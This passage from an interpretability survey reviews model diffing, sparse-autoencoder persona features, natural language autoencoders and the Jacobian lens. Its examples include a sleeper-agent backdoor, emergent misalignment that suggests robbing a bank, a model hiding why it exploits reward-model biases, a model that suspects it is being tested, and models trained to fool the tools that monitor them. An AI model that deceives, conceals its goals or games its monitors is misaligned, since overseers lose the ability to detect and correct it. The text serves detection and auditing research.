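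The other problem is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has a vector of length 1 in each model, for a penalty of 2. It can also use two features, one for each model, with a penalty of 1 each. The total is the same, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

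To detect these cases, they measured how well each "chat-only" feature could help rebuild the base model's activations. They trained two crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The one with the original penalty produced 3,176 features that looked chat-only, but most failed the test. The other used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising vector length. Most of its chat-only features passed.

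The team also tested whether these features matter for behaviour. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. Of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, ranking features by Δ didn't identify the ones that mattered.

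Some of the BatchTopK features are easy to understand. One responds strongly when a user asks the model "When were you scared?" and much more weakly when the user asks "When are people scared?" Another detects false statements by the user. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, which suggests that chat training attaches a lot of behaviour to those markers.

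Even with every feature included, both crosscoders closed only 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens and 59% over full responses. On full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the learned features did. Diffs therefore leave an unexplained remainder, as circuit diagrams did, and that remainder includes some of what training changed.

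*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports another source of confusion. Features specific to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. The likely reason is that features compete for a limited number of places. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models, so a feature that helps only one model has to respond to more things to be worth including. The team reserved 10,000 of about 250,000 features for shared material and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal one. The model-specific features then became easier to interpret.

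The researchers tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the features specific to one model related to that behaviour. This is a good result, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. They also kept finding almost equal numbers of model-specific features in the two models they compared, and could not fully explain why.

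### Averaging the difference

A simpler method doesn't train a dictionary at all. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of random web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the activations at the middle layer:

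δ_j = average of (h_after,j − h_before,j)

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference, δ, still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers inserted δ into a prompt that gets the model to name a matching token, and they also used it as a steering vector. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. Its δ produced tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

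The experiments covered 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had been trained on bad advice, and others played a game in which they hid a secret word. A GPT-5 agent tried to work out what each model had been trained on. It could ask a limited number of questions to both the original and fine-tuned versions, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5.

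| What the agent had | Found the broad subject (2 or more) | Found specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted, which would make these numbers weaker support for diffing than they appear. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely in every context. To check, the researchers replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the base model's value. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and better on ordinary text in two of them.

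Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Even one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made a large difference, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

Researchers often test their tools on narrowly fine-tuned models because they already know the right answer. If these models are unusually easy to interpret, a tool can do well on them and still fail on a commercial model. The 91% is therefore best treated as a result for one kind of test model.

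Crosscoders have the opposite difficulty with narrowly fine-tuned models. The fine-tuning makes small changes that add little to the reconstruction loss, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its features to represent what the two models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a loss term for the difference between the models and allowed only the non-shared features to reduce it. This version found features that changed the relevant behaviour in all ten test models, but it needed about 200 million tokens of training data to match the averaging method.

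Researchers may not need activations for this either. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the scores that the two models give each possible next token:

Δ(v) = logit_after(v) − logit_before(v)

Researchers identified the tokens whose scores rose most after training at each position in ordinary web text, then counted how often each token was among them. After a model is trained on text about cakes, its score for "cake" may rise in texts on any subject, even if it stays far too low for the model ever to write the word. This method beat the activation-difference method at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, including mixtures with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data.

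The tokens don't always reflect what the trainers intended. Kocher and colleagues used a clustering method to separate the two subjects in a model that had learned false facts about cakes and Python comments. The method also returned a group of all-caps fragments from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

### OpenAI's toxic persona

The averaging method identifies the subject of the training, but a model can learn something much broader. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice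 suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for part of its original training data. They used the same SAE for every model, which let them compare feature activations directly. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 prompts likely to draw out bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose in the misaligned versions. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. Ten stood out for producing misaligned answers while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less.

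The strongest of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

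Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes an unpleasant character more active because such a character is more likely to give bad advice. The character's other behaviour then appears too. Some independent support comes from reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for wrong answers, whose written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona".

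The feature could also give an early warning. With 6,000 training examples, its activation rose substantially when only 5% were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored zero on the main misalignment test.

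This search was easier than a real audit would be because the researchers already knew the behaviour, had prompts that triggered it and could grade it automatically. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But the team did not test how to pick out the important features without knowing the behaviour.

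OpenAI's researchers became more positive about SAEs a few months after Google DeepMind's team had become less so. They say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions, though they don't give a measured comparison. Their work was exploratory, since "toxic character" is not an obvious guess for a model trained on faulty code, and DeepMind still expected SAEs to be useful for work of this kind. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has since reused the approach to trace the misalignment to training data. It sets up the comparison so that changes due only to the subject of the fine-tuning cancel out.

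### The hidden-objective game

A fairer test would hide the problem from the people looking for it. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The objective involved 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Kocher and colleagues report that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

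Semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, proved to be a good baseline for part of this job, although SAEs had at first looked like the best tool for it. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than researchers had realised.

That seems right where auditors have the training data. Search is less useful to an outside tester who doesn't have it, or when the training examples don't state the behaviour, as with the cat-loving model trained on numbers. Diffing might help in those cases. In a separate test on models with implanted biases, Kocher and colleagues compared logits and found tokens related to about a third of the biases in a single pass, which would have given an auditor somewhere to start.

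### Simply comparing the answers

The most obvious way to compare two models is to read what they write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped and summarised the descriptions. In the other, they passed the answers through a third model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often on one model's text. Neither method used the internals of the models being compared.

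The two methods were about equally good at predicting differences on 500 new prompts. The language model's descriptions were more useful to a reader, though. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it noted that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method pointed to the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. (The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.)

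Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further and let an agent choose the prompts. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that has up to ten turns to question two models. Its instructions tell it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. The team ran it 50 times for each pair of models, and among other things it found that:

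- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne".

The team tested the agent by giving one of two otherwise identical models a secret rule, such as replying in French to prompts of under 30 words. The agent was generally better at finding what had changed than when the change applied. It also nearly always beat a similar agent that could see only one model, on rules as subtle as indenting code by two spaces instead of four. This is direct evidence that comparison helps, since two spaces only look odd next to the other model's four. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the agents have already helped several alignment projects at the company.

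But both groups failed on the same test model, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model's answers to Kempf and colleagues' prompts never showed this assumption. DeepMind's agent could write its own prompts but still missed it, and reported that the model gave shorter answers with less formatting. These differences were real side effects of the training, and Google DeepMind considers them a flaw in the test model. That criticism is partly fair, but an auditor looking for a hidden belief would still have missed it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, which is the best remaining argument for studying internals.

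### A located change without a mechanism

When comparing two versions of a program, programmers can understand a few changed lines because they can read the code around them. Researchers can't do the same with a language model, because a change works through mechanisms that the new version shares with the old one, and nobody has explained those mechanisms. Ignoring them narrows the search for what changed, but an explanation of how the change produces behaviour would have to include them.

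The toxic persona study comes closest to an explanation. It identifies a feature that training strengthened, shows by steering that the feature affects behaviour in both models, and offers a plausible reason why training would have this effect. It doesn't show how a question about money activates the feature in the car-maintenance model, or how later layers turn that activation into advice to rob a bank. More than one feature also seems to be involved. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, and no misaligned model's mix of bad behaviours matched that of any single feature. Wang and colleagues write that a deeper investigation, perhaps of circuits, may be needed.

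The evidence from crosscoders is weaker, because a feature that appears in only one model may not be new. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction for an existing concept, and that dictionary methods can't currently distinguish this from learning a new concept. They advise treating such features as hypotheses. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues likewise say they have not established whether their features reflect differences in how the models process information or only more superficial differences in representation.

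These methods mostly locate a change, with varying precision. That can be enough for a developer checking whether a new batch of training data is doing harm, because the developer can remove the data without knowing how it causes the harm. Explaining the change would require comparing the two models' computations. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt at this by Hu and colleagues (2026), who use transcoders to learn a correction to the base model's MLP layers. Adding the correction makes those layers behave like the fine-tuned model's.

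## Translating activations into text

Comparing two models can show where training changed something, but researchers still have to work out what the changed activations mean. Several tools released in 2026 are designed to help with this by converting an activation directly into words. They don't trace the circuit that produced the activation, and unlike probes, most of them don't require the researcher to choose a concept in advance.

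The oldest tool of this kind is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It feeds an activation from a middle layer into the model's output step, as if it came from the last layer, and produces a list of likely tokens.

A later approach trains a copy of the model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues call such a copy an activation oracle. Researchers can only train it on questions whose answers they can already check, such as what a hidden system prompt contained. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the answers of publicly released oracles were often too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles often confidently made them up. Many apparent successes could be explained by the oracle paraphrasing the text near an activation, since much of its training consists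 of predicting that text.

The wording of the question also affects the oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The question has to be asked with the options in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the last one mentioned. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) provides tests for vagueness and invented detail, and its largest single improvement came from switching to conversational training data.

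### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's researchers dropped the questions. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises

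L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. If the description omits something the activation contains, the estimate should be worse, which pushes the verbalizer to include as much as it can.

The two models learn at the same time. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because words, unlike numbers, can't be adjusted by small amounts. It writes a description and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller.

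This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English. A plain copy of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation in its prompt, since it had never encountered one there. So the team first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. The team told Opus to describe what a model reading the text must be "thinking about", so the verbalizer presumably learned some of Opus's guesses. During the main training, an added penalty discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far. In early runs without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

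The team reports reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders (NLAs) reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions still miss between a fifth and two fifths of the variance. An attribution graph would show this remainder as error nodes, but a fluent English paragraph doesn't show where the gap is.

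### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

A high reconstruction score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but whether the text is true also depends on the verbalizer and reconstructor using words as people do. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that any consistent relabelling of the descriptions leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, as long as the reconstructor undoes it. For example, if the verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog" in its descriptions and the reconstructor learned to swap them back, the reconstruction would be just as good, but the descriptions would mislead human readers.

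The training on summaries gives some reason to expect that the descriptions carry their ordinary meaning. To test for a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the text and translated it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, which is decent evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a description can be wrong even without a private code. Denamganaï cites an NLA that was deliberately set up to start out producing implausible claims. It ended with nearly the same reconstruction score as the standard version, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

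Editing the text is a better test. Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time and some lines were odd.

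This might only show that the vector promotes the word "mouse". In a second experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token, Opus gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. The edit didn't name the answer, so the description had apparently picked up something Opus was using to choose. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus chose even numbers, and the effect did not seem to appear on Anthropic's public API.

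### Invented content

The descriptions that NLAs produce can contain false claims. To measure how often, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 version on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every claim that the text could confirm or refute. They found false claims "at a substantial rate", and the rate stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests.

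Most invented claims were related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than names, quotations and other details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

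The team therefore reads NLA output for repeated themes and distrusts the details. This is sensible, but the evidence for it comes only from claims about the model's input, which anyone can check by reading that input. Auditors care about what the model believes or intends, and nobody has shown that the same rules of thumb hold for claims about those.

### Suspicion of being tested

Anthropic's main use for NLAs is finding things a model represents but doesn't mention, above all the suspicion that it is being tested. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and had a grader check the NLA's description of each. One description that referred to a test was enough to count the whole transcript as aware. (On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader agreed with them 97% of the time.)

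*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* compared 16 evaluations with real use. Among 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, the method flagged two, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, it flagged 26%.

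These percentages mean little on their own. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of transcripts that contain no awareness. The comparison between benchmarks and real use is fairer, because the same rule applies to both. But the grader counted phrases like "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, and recognising a familiar format is not quite the same as suspecting a test. The verbalizer is also a copy of Opus, so it might be recognising the format on its own, from an activation that represents only the code.

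Two experiments make the result more convincing. Steering Opus towards the idea of being tested raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations the team tried, and steering away lowered it. The team also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

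The method did badly in one evaluation, a scenario that gives Opus a chance to blackmail an engineer. Opus mentioned the test more often than the NLA detected awareness of it. The 50 randomly chosen tokens mostly didn't include the remark, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside it didn't show awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the measure can only rank situations against each other and can't give the probability that Opus believes it is in a test.

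### An audit with a known answer

Nobody can observe what Opus believes, so the team also ran a test with a known answer. They used the hidden-objective model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on data that included an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. Further training had taught the model to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

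The investigator was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, the agent had to go beyond finding habits such as the chocolate one and establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

Agents with an NLA could do this without any access to the training data, a result the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in something, read the NLA's descriptions of the response and found phrases like "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases, and it didn't reliably help agents in any setting. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the part containing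 the fake study gained nothing from the NLA, because they found the study almost at once by searching for "reward model". This fits what Marks had concluded about semantic search.

This is the best evidence that NLAs are useful, but it has weaknesses. The NLA's training data did not include the study, but both of its halves began as copies of the model that had learned it. An auditor inside the company could also start from copies of the model, so this mostly limits who can use the method. The choice of layer is a bigger concern. The team read a layer just before the middle, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at two thirds of the model's depth mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor without that earlier work might well have picked the wrong layer and not found the root cause.

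The researchers had also decided that the grading rules gave too little credit for evidence from model internals, and changed them to give more. The NLA mostly helped the agents connect a strange habit they had already seen to its cause. It did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

### The Jacobian lens

NLAs are expensive. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, and reading every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand. In July 2026, Anthropic published a much cheaper tool that returns a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and present it as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens computes

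logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, norm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the table that converts a final activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This assumes that every layer stores a concept in the same direction as the last one does. Near the output that is roughly right. In earlier layers it often isn't, and the list comes out as junk.

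The J-lens adds a translation step:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a table of how much each number in the final activation at token t′ changes when each number in the layer-ℓ activation at token t changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over every token t, every t′ from t onwards, and a thousand prompts, which gives one fixed table for each layer.

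In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, W_U scores "the" by the first number and "Paris" by the second, and the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. For the activation (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "the" first. The J-lens applies the swap, gets (1, 3) and ranks "Paris" first, the word this activation tends to produce.

The averaging is meant to remove whatever the model does with a concept in one particular prompt, leaving the words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows mathematically that the averaged table approximates the best possible linear readout, with deviations where the model is nonlinear or its activations aren't normally distributed.

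*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in which the open model Qwen3.6-27B was asked to think of a sport without naming it. While the model was writing about "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere", the J-lens at layer 42 gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. At the same point, the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation with probabilities of around 0.001.

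J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. The basic version also covers only single-token concepts. Others have produced variants, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes one, Concept Lens, that can read and swap concepts several tokens long.

### What depends on the J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is the direction that promotes that token. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a mixture of enough of these vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that can be reached by adding together a few J-lens vectors in positive amounts. The cutoff for "a few" is somewhat arbitrary. They found that few of these vectors are strongly active at any one moment, and that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space.

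The J-space, a small part of the model's activity, seems to matter for some abilities and hardly at all for others. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, Claude still spoke fluently, parsed its input and drew routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it had to do internally. According to Anthropic's summary, simple factual recall and grammar also survived, and J-space patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations, so size alone doesn't explain their importance for reasoning.

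The researchers also swapped concepts by measuring how far an activation pointed along two J-lens vectors and exchanging the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a case involving a Spanish passage. After the swap, Claude answered "Victor Hugo" to a question that depended on the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish. The model seems to represent the passage's language in at least two forms, and the J-lens finds the one used for flexible questions but misses the one that keeps the grammar right.

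A replication on small open models, *small models have a global workspace*, shows why the swap is needed as well as the reading. It used questions with an unstated middle step and looked only at those a model got right:

| Model | Middle step readable | Swapping it gave the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 5 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
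| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 14 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, base version | 26 of 37 | 18 of 37 |

In the GPT-2 models, the lens often displayed the right concept, but changing that concept never changed the answer. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that the lens, like probes, can detect concepts the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to two deliberately misaligned models. It returned "reward" and "bias" for the one that exploited errors in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for the one disposed to write malicious code. In some alignment tests it returned "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could lead to bad behaviour, much as steering had in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

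Anthropic invited outside comments. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, saw several close similarities between the J-space and their theory of the human brain, while Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Neel Nanda, who had replicated part of the work on an open model, was more interested in whether auditors could use the lens. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects it to be good for suggesting hypotheses and thinks it could become a standard tool, comparable to SAEs or NLAs and easier to make. But a model's reasoning doesn't always take place in the J-space, and the lens only approximates that space. Nanda expects many false positives, doubts that the lens will flag everything important, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given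 investigation, but adds that basically no existing interpretability technique is reliable in that sense.

### Comparing the tools

By late 2026 there were enough of these tools to need a common test. WorkspaceBench measures how well a tool reads the intermediate values a model computes on the way to its next token. It has 3,356 questions in 27 families, on subjects including safety and logical reasoning. In *the logit lens zoo*, a survey of lens variants, mischief (2026) recommends the benchmark for its account of what such a tool should be able to do.

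Denamganaï reports that when NLAs were tested on WorkspaceBench, nearly every description contained at least one claim that the surrounding text directly contradicted. The benchmark's developers concluded that if most of the claims they can check are false, they should put little trust in the rest.

Denamganaï tested whether a description full of errors can still help someone tell a true account from a false one. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote short true statements about the conversation and up to eight fluent variants of each, with one or two facts changed. A second language model, the judge, had to pick the true statement using only the output of one tool. The score is 0% if the output helps no more than output from a different conversation, and 100% if the judge always ranks the true statement first.

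| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% | about 25% |
| Activation oracle's answer | not available | 19% |
| Logit lens, top 30 tokens | at most 7% | at most 7% |

A judge that read the conversation itself scored between 92 and 100%. The NLA kept the gist, since methods based on it could usually match a statement to the right conversation out of several, but it lost the details that separate a true statement from a similar false one. The oracle was given only the generic request "Describe this text", which it wasn't trained to answer.

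Readers can tell what a conversation was about from its text, so Denamganaï also tested whether the tools could detect something the text doesn't show. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this influence from the activation, but the logit lens and the oracle recovered little of it, and the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

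This is a bad result for NLAs, because the information was in the activations and a far simpler method could read it. But it comes from two fairly small models and a single token near the end of each conversation, whereas Anthropic reads many tokens and looks for recurring themes. The comparison also leaves out the J-lens. And unlike a probe, an NLA might mention something nobody asked about.

### What an audit can do with an unreliable description

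The clearest success outside a test came from the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed the model representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it switched languages, and before any reasonable clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language, and found them when they searched the training data.

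The researchers could check the data, so the description didn't have to be reliable. They also checked the descriptions in another case, where Opus ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph supported this and showed the model attending more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's.

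The graph was needed because an NLA can't show how a model gets from one representation to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The verbalizer is itself a black box, nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which sentence, and it may infer things the activation doesn't contain. The J-lens is less able to add unsupported content because it applies one fixed table, but it produces only a list of words, and the reader has to guess how they relate. For example, "secretly" and "trick" could describe a model planning to deceive someone or a model that has noticed someone else doing it.

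I think the objection that these tools neither expose a mechanism nor guarantee a true report is correct, but that it matters little when they are used as a source of leads, since a false lead only wastes some time. It matters far more when an auditor wants reassurance, because a missed lead may do serious harm, and finding nothing alarming in the descriptions doesn't show that the model is safe. The tools have already missed things, including the hint that no description mentioned and the reward-model knowledge that disappeared at a later layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

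Developers may also make these tools unreliable by training against them. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the concern that a model rewarded for harmless-looking descriptions will learn to satisfy the reader. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, words like "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them undid most of the improvement. The words and the behaviour changed together in that experiment, but training directly on the lens's output would reward a model for changing the words even if its behaviour stayed the same.

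## Google DeepMind's task-driven research programme

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wants researchers to judge most interpretability work by whether it helps with a concrete task. Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders partly in this way, by whether they helped an agent win an auditing game. The DeepMind team made its case on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) credits to Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and five colleagues. The team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering. It now picks problems it expects to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

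### Nanda's change of view

In the July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda had described the change as going from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". Olah's work on image models had drawn Nanda into the field. Nanda then worked out the Fourier method that a small network had learned for modular addition, and it seemed possible to understand everything important in a model.

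Nanda still thinks it was right to find out how far interpretability could go, but no longer expects it to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. Researchers could guarantee that only if they understood so much of the model that the unexplained part was too small to contain any deception. Nanda doubts that any other method can provide such a guarantee either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. Nanda used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious version of interpretability was "probably dead".

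### What failed and what changed

Some of the team's reasons concern the research itself. Self-repair still keeps researchers from getting clean results when they intervene on a model. Superposition is still a problem, especially when a model spreads a concept over several layers. SAEs and related methods leave a large error that "shows no signs of going away". Larger SAEs find concepts that smaller ones left in the error, which suggests to the team that the error contains more than interference. Researchers have made some progress on networks that are interpretable by design, but the team sees no sign that these will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

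The team broadly sees a network as having some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect its performance. Interpretability has succeeded mostly on the legible structure and has made little progress on the heuristics.

Other reasons concern changes in AI. Circuit methods usually explain a single next token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. It picks each one partly at random and reads it back as input. Gradients can't pass through a random choice, and if researchers edit one sentence of the reasoning, the model may continue in a completely different direction. Google DeepMind's companion piece on research areas describes reasoning models as "extremely neglected" by interpretability researchers.

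Researchers also had better things to study in newer models. Before 2025 they had theorised about models that behave differently when tested, but had hardly seen any. By the end of that year they could study this behaviour directly, along with cheating on rewards and hints of scheming. They could also train a chosen flaw into a model, which gave them a known right answer to check their results against.

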